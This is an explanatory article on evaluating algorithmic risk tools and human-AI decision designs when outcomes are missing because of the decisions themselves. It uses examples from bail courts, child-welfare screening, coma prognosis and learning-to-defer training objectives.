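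The reversal depends on exchangeability, which is doubtful here because workers hear things from the caller that are not in the model's data. Coston and colleagues support the reversal with two other results. In a simulation where they knew every potential outcome, the doubly robust method came closest to the truth, while the ordinary evaluation favoured the wrong model. And if each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, the second would have included 73% of the children whom social workers later placed outside the home, compared with slightly more than half for the first. However, social workers decide on placement, so this check measures agreement with their judgement and doesn't directly measure harm to children.

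### Using lenient decision-makers

Another way to learn about detained people is to look at judges who release similar people. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, use this idea in a method called contraction. It requires a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and it compares an algorithm with a strict judge as follows:

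1. Take the cases of the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 150 offend.
2. Rank those 900 people by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Move the riskiest from release to detention until the release rate equals the strict judge's. If the strict judge releases 700 of 1,000, the algorithm detains 200 more people.
4. Count the offences by those who remain. If 80 of the 200 offended, 70 offences remain.
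5. Compare this with the strict judge's record. If the 700 people whom the strict judge released committed 100 offences, the algorithm would have prevented 30 of them without detaining more people.

No step requires a guess about the 200 people, because the lenient judge released them and the court knows what they did. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) summarizes this work as concluding that algorithms can outperform some judges.

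Contraction can test an algorithm only at release rates below the lenient judge's, and it assumes the algorithm would also detain the 100 people the lenient judge detained. A real algorithm might release some of them and detain others instead. Rambachan and colleagues note that the method gives one value from the range consistent with the data.

That range can be much wider for one group. If the lenient judge releases 95% of group A but only 60% of group B, the outcomes of the algorithm's preferred decisions are unknown for at most 5% of group A but for up to 40% of group B. The method also depends on one judge's cases. If that judge has 1,000 cases and a tenth of them involve group B, the comparison for that group is based on 100 defendants.

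### Random assignment as an instrument

Chen, Li and Mao treat the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable. An instrument is something that changes the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. Three conditions make the assignment of judges a valid instrument:

- Relevance: some judges release more people than others with the same recorded features.
- Independence: among people with the same recorded features, the assignment is unrelated to their hidden characteristics and to what they would do if released.
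- Exclusion: the judge affects the recorded outcome only through the decision to release.

Exclusion would fail if a lenient judge also ordered electronic monitoring more often, since release would then mean different things under different judges.

In the example, suppose a strict and a lenient judge each hear half of group B's cases. The strict judge releases 40% of defendants, and those who offend make up 3% of all the judge's defendants. For the lenient judge, the figures are 60% and 7%. Together they give group B's overall figures of 50% and 5%. The instrumental estimate divides the difference in offences by the difference in releases:

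(7% − 3%) ÷ (60% − 40%) = 20%

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would and some others, this is the offence rate among those others. It equals the rate for the whole group only if the people whose release depends on the judge are, on average, as risky as everyone else with the same recorded features. Chen, Li and Mao prove that the formula gives the right answer exactly when a condition of this kind holds, and they call the condition overly strong. For example, if half of the 40% whom even the lenient judge detains would have offended, the true rate for the group is 27%, but the formula still gives 20%.

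Without that condition, the assignment of judges still narrows the bounds. The strict judge's record is consistent with a true rate between 3% and 63%, and the lenient judge's with one between 7% and 47%. Because both judges hear similar cases, the true rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 7% to 47%. This range is narrower than 5% to 55%, but its width of 40 percentage points is still the share of group B that the lenient judge detains.

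Some researchers estimate the true rate by extending the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. For group B, a straight line through the two judges' figures gives 15%. A curve that also passes through zero, because a judge who releases nobody sees no offences, gives 20%. Records from two judges aren't enough to tell which is right, and the estimate is more uncertain the further the most lenient judge is from releasing everyone.

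Instrumental studies also often assume monotonicity, meaning that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter judge would. Rambachan and colleagues consider this assumption particularly unlikely to hold when the instrument is the assignment of decision-makers, because judges differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. The judge who finds the most people liable overall (59%) wrongly finds only 5% of careful people liable, while the judge who finds the fewest people liable (51%) wrongly finds 45% of careful people liable.

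Differences in skill between judges can badly distort the estimate for bail. Suppose a skilled judge releases 58% of group B, and the released defendants who offend make up 4% of the whole group. A less skilled judge releases 60%, and those who offend make up 10%. The formula divides the 6-point difference in offending by the 2-point difference in release, which gives an impossible offence rate of 300%. Less extreme cases give wrong answers that look plausible. A judge may also be lenient toward group A and strict toward group B, so an evaluator should measure leniency separately in each group.

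### Were the judges' overrides mistakes?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used differences between bail judges to test whether judges' overrides improve on an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and no data exist on how those people would have behaved if released. They estimated these missing outcomes from the records of other judges, who heard similar cases by chance and released more people.

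This comparison is the basis for their finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. It would be unfair to judges with other goals, but the law in that setting allows bail judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so a ban on overrides would also have prevented some good decisions.

The result averages over each judge's defendants, so it does not show whether a judge has useful private information about one group and mistaken beliefs about another. Checking this would require repeating the estimate within each group. If even lenient judges detain many members of a group, more of that group's estimate would come from extrapolation.

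### Limiting how different the missing cases can be

Rambachan and colleagues offer a compromise between assuming nothing and assuming that recorded features explain everything. The analyst sets limits on how much the risk of detained people can differ from that of released people with the same features, then calculates bounds.

Suppose detained people would have offended at between 1 and 2.5 times the rate of released people. The true rate would then lie between 16% and 20.8% in group A, and between 10% and 17.5% in group B. These bounds are much narrower than before, but those for group B are wrong because its true rate is 20%. Detained people would have offended at 2.25 times the rate of released people in group A, but at three times the rate in group B, which is above the assumed limit. A limit that is correct for one group can therefore be wrong for another, and this error can't be detected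 from the records.

An analyst can instead ask how much detained and released people would have to differ to make a conclusion uncertain. Among released people, group B looks safer than group A. But if detained people could be up to 2.2 times as likely to offend as released people, group B's highest possible rate would be 16%, the same as group A's lowest possible rate, so group B might not be safer overall. People who know the court can judge whether a ratio of 2.2 is plausible.

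Rambachan and colleagues apply this idea to personal loans at a large Australian bank, where an analysis that ignored the missing outcomes suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculate the "breakdown" level, the amount of hidden difference at which this gap would disappear across all applicants. In lending, outcomes can be missing because the bank refused the applicant or because the applicant refused the bank's terms, so the analyst has to consider the reasons for both.

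Sometimes an evaluator can show that one algorithm is better than another without knowing the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the fairness-accuracy frontier. An algorithm is on this frontier if no alternative improves accuracy for either of two groups, or fairness between them, without worsening another of these three measures. They measure accuracy by the share of decisions that are wrong, and fairness by how similar the two groups' rates of a given decision are. This fairness measure depends only on the decisions, so the missing outcomes make only accuracy uncertain.

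Suppose an algorithm recommends detention for a certain type of defendant. In the past, judges released 90 of every 100 such defendants, and 5 of those released offended. Even if all 10 detained defendants would have offended, detention would be the wrong decision for 85 of the 100. Recommending release would therefore be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes were. If this type makes up the same share of both groups, switching to release improves accuracy in both and leaves the difference between their detention rates unchanged.

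Liu, Molinari and Velez give a general test of whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier under at least one possible pattern of missing outcomes. If it isn't, they construct a single alternative that improves accuracy for both groups without making fairness worse, whichever pattern is true. This could matter in court, because US employment law can forbid a selection procedure if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. For other measures of accuracy and fairness, they locate the frontier exactly by assuming that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, an assumption with the same weakness as exchangeability. The October 2026 draft contains no application to real data, so it isn't yet clear how often the test gives a useful answer.

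### Treating agreement among experts as an answer

When nearly every decision-maker makes the same choice, there are no lenient judges to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose treating that agreement as evidence. They train a model to predict the human decision and find cases where the predicted chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5%. In those cases, they fill in the outcome that the experts evidently expected. For example, the method records an offence for a defendant whom every judge would detain, and records that a child did not need to leave home when every hotline worker would dismiss the call.

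They tested this on first reports about 47,305 children in Allegheny County. The method made little difference to overall performance, because workers confidently dismissed only a few calls. In a partly artificial version of the data, a model trained only on recorded outcomes performed badly on cases that experts would confidently have dismissed, and filling in the outcomes corrected this. But the researchers had built that version so that the experts were right about those cases, so the test shows that the method can pass on expert knowledge, not that real experts have it.

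Most organisations record only one expert's decision per case, which makes it hard to observe whether experts agree. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) infer agreement by measuring how much each expert's past decisions influence a model's prediction of what experts would do. If the prediction is confident and doesn't depend on just one or two experts, they conclude that experts would agree. This also works when managers don't assign cases at random, for example when some workers handle only night calls.

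Experts may agree because they share a prejudice. Suppose judges always detain a fifth of group B, though only 30% of those detained would offend. If the method counts them all as offenders, group B's estimated offending rate rises from 20% to 34%, even if every other estimate is perfect. A model trained on these outcomes would repeat the prejudice, and an evaluator who treated them as correct would count the prejudice as accuracy. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues suggest checking whether the groups would receive favourable decisions at similar rates. They acknowledge that this check is not conclusive, because a difference could reflect prejudice or a real difference in need.

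### Asking experts to guess

A more expensive approach is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' guesses about patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors often withdraw life support when they expect no recovery, and once the patient dies, no one can know whether the patient would have recovered. A model trained to count these deaths as failures to recover partly learns to predict when doctors withdraw life support. If doctors then withdraw treatment because of the model's predictions, those predictions will appear correct.

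Of 2,497 patients, 1,429 had no usable outcome, 867 because of withdrawal and 562 because of another event such as organ failure or a second arrest. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. Most of their estimates were 1% or lower. Among the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered.

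Shen and colleagues compared models on both sets of patients. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25.

| | Trained on known outcomes only | Strongly adjusted to the experts' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, known outcomes | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| Brier score, known outcomes | 0.116 | 0.407 |
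| Average distance from experts' guesses, unknown outcomes | 41 points | 5 points |

Both models ranked patients with known outcomes equally well, so AUROC alone would not distinguish them. But the first model gave patients with unknown outcomes a far higher chance of recovery than the experts did, while the second greatly underestimated the chance of recovery for patients who did recover. A moderately adjusted model fell between the two. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for patients with known and unknown outcomes and choosing openly between them.

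The experts' guesses are not outcomes, so a model that agrees with them may still be wrong. Experts may share the pessimism that led the patients' own doctors to stop treatment. The patients also came from a single hospital, whose practices helped determine which patients' outcomes were missing.

The published percentages imply that outcomes were missing for about 76% of patients in the most severe category of coma, but only about 30% of those in a coma with mild organ dysfunction. The shares were almost equal by sex, at about 58% of women and 57% of men, but doctors could still have been better at predicting which men would not recover than which women would not. A demographic group with more severe cases would also have a larger share of missing outcomes, even if doctors applied the same rule to everyone.

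### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

All these methods try to recover an outcome that nobody recorded. A different problem arises when the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for what the decision-maker cares about. Courts, for example, record who is arrested when they want to know who offends. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish such measurement error from selective labels and from the effects of the decision itself, and show that one dataset can have all three. They found that few experiments on human-AI decisions had examined such problems.

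Releasing everyone would solve the problem of selective labels, but it would not show which offences the police missed. A proxy's errors are also usually not random, and Zanger-Tishler et al. (2024) point to research in several fields, including offending, in which the gap between true and proxy outcomes follows a pattern. In a well-known medical case, an algorithm used the cost of care to predict who needed extra help. As De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues recount, Black patients in the United States often have lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

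Choosing an outcome that is recorded for everyone can mean accepting a poorer measure of risk. In child welfare, placement outside the home is a serious outcome, but the county records it only for families it investigates. Placement also misses at-risk children whom social workers can protect without removing them. Coston and colleagues instead chose new reports to the hotline, which the county records for every family. But a new report shows only that someone was worried enough to call, and teachers or neighbours may watch some families more closely than others.

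The two problems can also cancel out. In the earlier example, 20% of each group would offend if released, but among the defendants who are released, 16% of group A and 10% of group B offend. If police make an arrest for half of group A's offences and 80% of group B's, the arrest rate among released defendants is 8% in both groups. The groups correctly appear equally risky, but only by coincidence. An evaluator who corrected perfectly for the missing outcomes but still counted arrests would find arrest rates of 10% in group A and 16% in group B, and would wrongly conclude that group B is more dangerous.

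## Can an experiment show whether AI helped when outcomes are missing?

An experiment can show how much AI advice changed the number of wrong decisions, even if nobody knows the total with or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this for a design that randomises, for each case, whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. A person still makes every decision, so a court can run the experiment even where the law bars software from deciding.

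The Dane County experiment used case numbers to randomise cases. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the risk scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to produce them; if it was odd, the judge got no printout. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that only the clerk knew which numbers were pending, so prosecutors could not steer a case toward one arm. Staff calculated the scores for every case, including those where the judge never saw them.

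### What the design assumes

The method rests on four assumptions:

- Chance decides which cases come with advice, at least among cases with the same recorded features.
- Every kind of case can end up in either arm.
- The advice affects the outcome only through the decision.
- Advice in one case does not affect the decision in another.

Randomisation guarantees the first two. The third would fail if a judge told defendants that a risk score had rated them dangerous and this changed their behaviour. It may not fully hold in Dane County. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) write in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that defence lawyers also had access to the recommendation, so the lawyers could have told their clients. The tool also recommends a level of supervision. If judges who saw the printout required check-ins more often, people with signature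 bonds might have offended less in that arm even though the bail decision was the same.

Unlike most of the observational methods for missing outcomes, the design needs no assumption about why judges release some people and detain others.

### Why the change in errors is known when the errors are not

Some defendants in each arm would not offend if released. The judge either releases them, and the court sees that they did not offend, or detains them needlessly, and nobody learns that they would not have offended. Randomisation makes their share of all defendants the same in both arms, apart from chance. So if advice raises the share of defendants whom judges correctly release, it must lower the share whom they needlessly detain by the same amount.

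In an invented court, advice has these effects:

| Share of all defendants (invented example) | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and offended (false negatives) | 12% | 11% | −1 point |
| Released and did not offend | 58% | 61% | +3 points |
| Detained, would not have offended (false positives) | unknown | unknown | −3 points |

With advice, the total error rate falls by 4 percentage points, however many false positives there were. False positives could be anywhere from 3% to 30% of defendants without advice, and from 0% to 27% with it. The total error rate could therefore have fallen from 15% to 11%, from 42% to 38%, or by the same amount anywhere in between.

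With ℓ as the weight of a false positive relative to a false negative, the general formula is

change in risk = (change in releases followed by an offence) − ℓ × (change in releases without one)

An analyst can calculate the change in risk by scoring each case 1 for a release followed by an offence, −ℓ for a release without one and 0 for a detention. The change is the average score with advice minus the average without it.

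Advice can increase offences and still reduce total errors. Suppose releases followed by an offence rise from 12% to 13% of cases, and releases without one rise from 58% to 63%. Needless detentions then fall by 5 points, so if the two errors count equally, the total falls by 4 points. The advice does harm only if a needless detention is less than a fifth as bad as a release followed by an offence.

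The same reasoning works within a subgroup, because randomisation also balances the two arms there. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the invented court's defendants. Advice raises its releases followed by an offence from 8% to 10%, and lowers its releases without one from 42% to 38%. Errors in group B then rise by 6 points. Since the overall change is −4 points, errors among everyone else must fall by about 5.1 points. Judges detain about half of group B, so the bounds on its error rate would be very wide, but the change in that rate is still a single figure, subject only to sampling error.

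### Why AI alone gets only bounds

No arm of the experiment lets the AI decide. An evaluator can compute what the AI would have decided, but does not always know whether that decision would have been right.

When the AI and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the comparison is unaffected. When the judge released someone the AI would detain, the court knows what that person did. But when the judge detained someone the AI would release, either the judge or the AI was wrong, and we can't tell which from the records.

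In another invented example, the judge releases 20% of each group against the AI's advice. That 20% is made up of 14 percentage points who do not offend and 6 who do, so the AI is 8 points behind the judge on these cases. The groups differ in how many people the judge detains against the AI's advice.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge detains, AI would release | 5% | 20% |
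| AI's error rate minus the judge's, at the lowest | +3 points | −12 points |
| AI's error rate minus the judge's, at the highest | +13 points | +28 points |

The AI is certainly worse than the judge in group A, but it could be much better or much worse in group B. The bounds are therefore widest for a group in which judges often detain people the AI recommends releasing, which is also where replacing the judge would change the most.

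Randomisation narrows the bounds somewhat. If judges who see the advice release more of the people the AI would release, an analyst observes more of the otherwise missing outcomes in their arm and can use them for both comparisons.

### What the Dane County experiment found

In the 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge's agreement with the advice rose by 5.6 points, but the judge's decisions did not clearly improve. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in total errors, false negatives or false positives for new crimes. The same was true within each subgroup (white, non-white, male and female arrestees), and for missed court dates and new violent crimes.

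Imai and colleagues' published counts, from a slightly earlier version of the data, illustrate the arithmetic. Without advice, 22.4% of cases had a signature bond and a new crime, and 52.4% had a signature bond and no new crime. With advice, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5. Missing outcomes make such comparisons less precise. At these rates, detecting a 5-point change takes about 4,100 cases per arm, compared with about 1,250 in the earlier example where every answer was known.

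The counts also show how often each group received a signature bond:

| | Cases | Signature bond without advice | Signature bond with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 154 | 79% | 92% |
| White women | 246 | 79% | 79% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 71% | 70% |
| White men | 757 | 76% | 73% |

Decisions changed most for non-white women, of whom 17 out of 81 had to post cash bail without the advice and 6 out of 73 with it. A test of this group alone gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for looking at four groups. We also can't tell from the counts whether the extra leniency improved decisions. The error rate in this group fell by about 13 percentage points if the additional signature bonds went to women who would not offend, but rose by as much if they went to women who would.

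The finding of no significant change is weak evidence that the advice did not harm small groups. If outcomes vary among women about as much as among everyone, the confidence interval for the change in errors extends about 16 points either way for all women and 25 points for non-white women.

The comparison with the algorithm alone gave a clearer result. In hearings where the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, the judge granted a signature bond to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and imposed cash bail on 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. Even if all 89 of those cash bail decisions were needless, the tool alone would impose more needless cash bail than the judge if at least 90 of the 195 committed no new crime. About 70% of all people given a signature bond in these hearings committed none.

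Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the judge alone, both overall and among non-white and male arrestees. For non-white arrestees, the tool's total error rate was also higher. Overall, the judge alone was preferable if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. The tool was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. For white and female arrestees, the comparison was inconclusive at every ratio, so the experiment does not show whether the tool would have served them better or worse.

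Evaluators can use the same data to test an algorithm that did not exist at the time of the hearings. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the tool's inputs for each arrestee and told it to decide as a Dane County judge. It would also have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge in every group examined. Newer models might do better, and an evaluator could check them without running another experiment.

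### The final results of the trial

All these figures come from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. The version of the analysis published in September 2025 still uses these data, although a summary of the final report appeared in January 2024. The final report covers hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up.

Danser and colleagues confirm that the advice changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond with the advice and 58% without it. But 28% of all arrestees committed a new crime when the advice was available and 27% when it wasn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also found no significant changes in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

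The summary's conclusion that the tool "caused no harms" is stronger than the evidence allows, especially for small groups. The summary also compares outcomes, not errors, so it does not repeat the analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues on the full data.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with different risk scores missed court at similar rates. Or cash bail may hardly change behaviour, in which case even excellent advice about bail could not have reduced crime.

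### Deciding when to show the advice

Because the experiment identifies how advice changes errors for each kind of case, an analyst can look for a rule for showing advice only for the kinds where it reduces errors.

Suppose advice lowers the error rate by 4 points in group A, which has 90% of the cases, and raises it by 6 points in group B. Showing the advice in every case lowers the overall error rate by 3.0 points. Showing it only in group A's cases lowers the overall rate by 3.6 points and harms neither group on average. The law may forbid a rule that depends on race or sex, in which case the analyst would need to find other features that separate helpful from harmful advice.

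Ben-Michael and colleagues considered rules for when to show judges the tool's advice, based on its three risk scores. The best rule showed the advice only when the defendant had fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime, and also had a warning flag for violence. Only about 300 of the 1,891 cases had that flag. The rule lowered the error rate by 1 percentage point compared with never showing the advice.

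They also sought a rule for when a judge should follow the tool. Because the missing outcomes allow only bounds on the tool's error rate, they chose the rule that did best under the least favourable assumption about those outcomes. That rule was to follow the tool in similarly extreme cases, and it lowered the worst-case error rate by 0.4 points. Both gains are small, and a rule chosen from many needs testing on new cases, with separate results for each group.

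A rule for when to show advice can also change what missing advice means. In the experiment, whether the judge received a printout depended only on the case number, so a missing printout gave no information about the defendant. Under the new rule, it would reveal that the defendant's scores were not extreme. Judges might respond to that information in ways the experiment can't show.

### Predicting the results of designs nobody has tried

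*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) addresses this problem with one curve, V(x). V(x) is the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that the answer is "yes". The AI's probabilities must be calibrated.

The main assumption is that how well people perform depends only on x. They must do equally well whether "70%" is the AI's exact estimate for this case or the average of a batch of cases for which it estimated 50% or 90%. If so, V is what economists call a sufficient statistic, meaning that a designer who knows V doesn't also need to know how people think, how hard they work or how they misread probabilities. The predicted accuracy of any design is the average of V over the probabilities people would see. For cases the AI decides itself, accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

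Agarwal and colleagues estimated V by asking 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each as true or false, with estimates from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. According to the curve, people who see an estimate of 57% are right 64% of the time, better than the 57% they would get by copying the AI. People who see 81% are right only 79% of the time, so they would do better by copying the AI. The best design therefore lets the AI decide when its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, and otherwise shows people the estimate and lets them decide.

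| Design | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its estimate for the rest | 75.1% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate for each | 74.8% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| People decide every case and see one of three levels | 73.2% |
| People decide every case without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |

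The AI alone would score 73.3%. When the researchers tested all five designs on new participants, every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. This was a demanding test because most of the predictions were for designs that the first experiment had not included. The results also suggest that showing people the AI's estimate adds almost nothing once the AI decides the cases it is confident about.

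The curve can also predict the effect of using a better AI, since V describes people, not the AI. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design still left some cases to people, but its predicted accuracy was negligibly higher than the AI's alone.

Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can estimate V separately for subgroups of cases or decision-makers. Suppose people who see an AI estimate of 80% are right 75% of the time in group A and 86% in group B. Letting the AI decide those cases would raise accuracy to 80% in group A but lower it to 80% in group B. This calculation requires that the AI be calibrated within each group and that each group have enough decisions to estimate a whole curve.

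The assumption is least plausible when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. If their information is identical, a person who learns that the AI's estimate for a case is exactly 50% can only guess, but a person shown 50% as the average of the AI's high-confidence estimates can still get every answer right. The fact-checkers' estimates were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones). The correlation may be much higher when a radiologist and an AI read the same scan.

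The method also needs the right answers, so a court could not estimate V directly from its records.

### When advice spills over into other cases

In Dane County, the same decision-makers worked with and without the tool's printouts. A judge who sees that the tool gives weight to missed court dates may start to do the same in cases without a printout. Decisions in those cases then partly reflect the tool's advice, so the experiment understates its effect. If advice would lower errors by 4 points but half of its influence carries over to cases without a printout, the measured effect is only 2 points.

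Imai and colleagues report evidence consistent with no spillover, and both analyses use only each person's first arrest. This stops advice about a defendant from influencing that defendant's later cases, but a judge could still learn from one case to the next. Randomising by judge or courthouse would reduce that risk but require many more cases, because decisions by the same judge resemble each other.

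### When the right decision depends on both potential outcomes

So far, a decision has counted as right or wrong according to what the person would do if released. But whether cash bail is worthwhile also depends on what the person would do under cash bail. Imai and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of case:

| | Offends with a signature bond | Offends with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
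| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Risky | Yes | Yes |

They assume that cash bail never causes an offence, which could be false if raising the money pushes someone into crime. Advice then reduces offences only by moving preventable cases to cash bail:

fall in offence rate = (share of preventable cases) × (rise in cash bail among them)

Danser and colleagues estimate that about 5% of arrestees in Dane County were preventable cases. If advice moved a fifth of them to cash bail, the offence rate would fall by 1 percentage point. Detecting a fall from 27.5% to 26.5% takes about 31,000 cases per arm, so the trial could easily have missed it.

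Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure counts cash bail as correct for any defendant who would offend on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not prevent the offence. They acknowledge this limitation. Suppose advice moves 50 of 1,000 defendants from signature bonds to cash bail, and all 50 would offend either way. The measured error rate falls by 5 percentage points, but the court has prevented no offences, and 50 more people have to find the money or stay in jail. If such cases are more common in one group, that group bears more of the burden of an apparent improvement.

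The experiment shows whether advice made judges stricter or more lenient in each of the three kinds of case, but not by how much. To estimate the size, Imai and colleagues need a stronger assumption, exchangeability, which many observational methods also use. On that assumption, they found suggestive evidence that advice made judges more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward risky men. This widened an existing gap between the sexes but had little effect on racial differences. The assumption may not hold, because judges sometimes also heard about a defendant's job, family and years in the area, which the data did not include. If lawyers mention these ties more often for women than for men, the error in the estimates could differ by sex.

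## How does a system learn which cases to hand to a person?

The most accurate design in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment had the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest. In learning to defer, developers train a model together with a rule for choosing which cases go to a person, and the rule also takes into account how well the person handles each kind of case.

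### The ideal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that makes the fewest errors. With a cost for the person's time, it hands over a case when

P(person is right | x) − c > highest class probability

Here x is everything the system has recorded about the case. The highest class probability is the probability the model assigns to its top answer, which is also the chance that this answer is right if the model's probabilities are accurate. The term c is in the same units, so c = 0.05 means the organisation would accept five more errors per 100 cases to save the person's time.

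A person who knows nothing beyond the input x can't outperform a perfect model of x, so deferring to a person helps only if the model is imperfect or the person knows something else.

### Why low confidence is the wrong test

Selective prediction is simpler than learning to defer. The model withholds its answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, however good the person is at that kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced learning to defer, describes a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. For other illnesses, the doctor may be so good that even a fairly confident model should hand over the case.

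With invented numbers, and a threshold of 80% confidence:

| | Model right | Doctor right | Low-confidence test | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma without pigment | 60% | 50% | Doctor | Model |
| Illness the doctor knows well | 85% | 95% | Model | Doctor |

If the two kinds of case are equally common, the ideal rule is right 77.5% of the time and the model alone 72.5%. The low-confidence test is right only 67.5% of the time, which is worse than never using the doctor. Madras and colleagues prove that training for selective prediction is equivalent to training for deferral if the person's expected loss is the same in every case.

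### When one figure for everyone harms a group

The ideal rule depends on the person's chance of being right in the case at hand, so using an average over too wide a range of cases can lead the system to hand over the wrong ones. Suppose nine tenths of a set of cases come from group A and one tenth from group B. The model is 70% sure of its answer in each case, and it is right 70% of the time in both groups.

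| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Person right | 78% | 62% | 76.4% |
| Gain from handing over | +8 points | −8 points | +6.4 points |

A system that uses only the pooled accuracy of 76.4% sends every case to the person, which lowers group B's accuracy by 8 points. Sending only group A's cases would avoid that loss and raise overall accuracy to 77.2%, so fairness and accuracy do not conflict here.

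A system that relies on the pooled figure can also deny the majority useful help. Subtracting 7 points per case for the person's time would lower the pooled figure to 69.4%, and the system would hand over nothing, even though group A's cases would still be worth handing over.

The model's own accuracy needs the same check. If the model were right in only 55% of the group B cases where its confidence was 70%, the person would be the better choice for those cases after all.

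In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that the deferral rule must be calibrated finely enough to identify which cases each team member handles better. They add that this calibration can't be achieved when the person relies on information the system can't observe.

### The first training objective

Madras and colleagues train the model on the loss of the whole team. With a charge γ for each deferral, the objective is to minimise

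sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + γ)]

Here s is 1 if the system hands over the case and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the model or the person gave to the true outcome. Because s jumps between 0 and 1, gradual training replaces it with π, the probability of deferral.

Suppose a patient is ill, and the model estimates the probability of illness at 70% while the doctor estimates it at 90%. The model's loss is 0.36 and the doctor's is 0.11. With γ = 0, the expected loss is 0.23 at π = 0.5 and 0.13 at π = 0.9, so training raises π for patients like this one.

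To discourage unequal treatment, Madras and colleagues add a penalty:

penalty = α × ½ × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates)

Each gap is the absolute difference between two groups, and α sets the weight given to equality relative to accuracy. The penalty applies to the team's final decisions, so if the doctor often misjudges group B, the system can reduce the penalty by keeping more of group B's cases for the model.

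The system can also reduce the penalty by making more errors in group A, which doesn't help anyone in group B. The accuracy term discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

### A loss that leads to the ideal rule

Mozannar and Sontag wanted training to lead to the ideal rule. Counting the team's errors directly doesn't work well, because the count changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. They replace it with a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimise. For one training case it is

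L = −log(q_y) − 1[m = y] × log(q_defer)

- y is the true answer and m is the person's answer.
- 1[m = y] equals 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise.
- The model gives a score g to each possible answer and one more to the option "defer".
- q_k = exp(g_k) ÷ (sum of exp(g) over all answers and "defer") turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
- q_y is the share of the true answer, and q_defer is the share of "defer".

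The first term rewards the model for giving the true answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only when the person was right. In use, the system hands a case to a person if "defer" scores highest.

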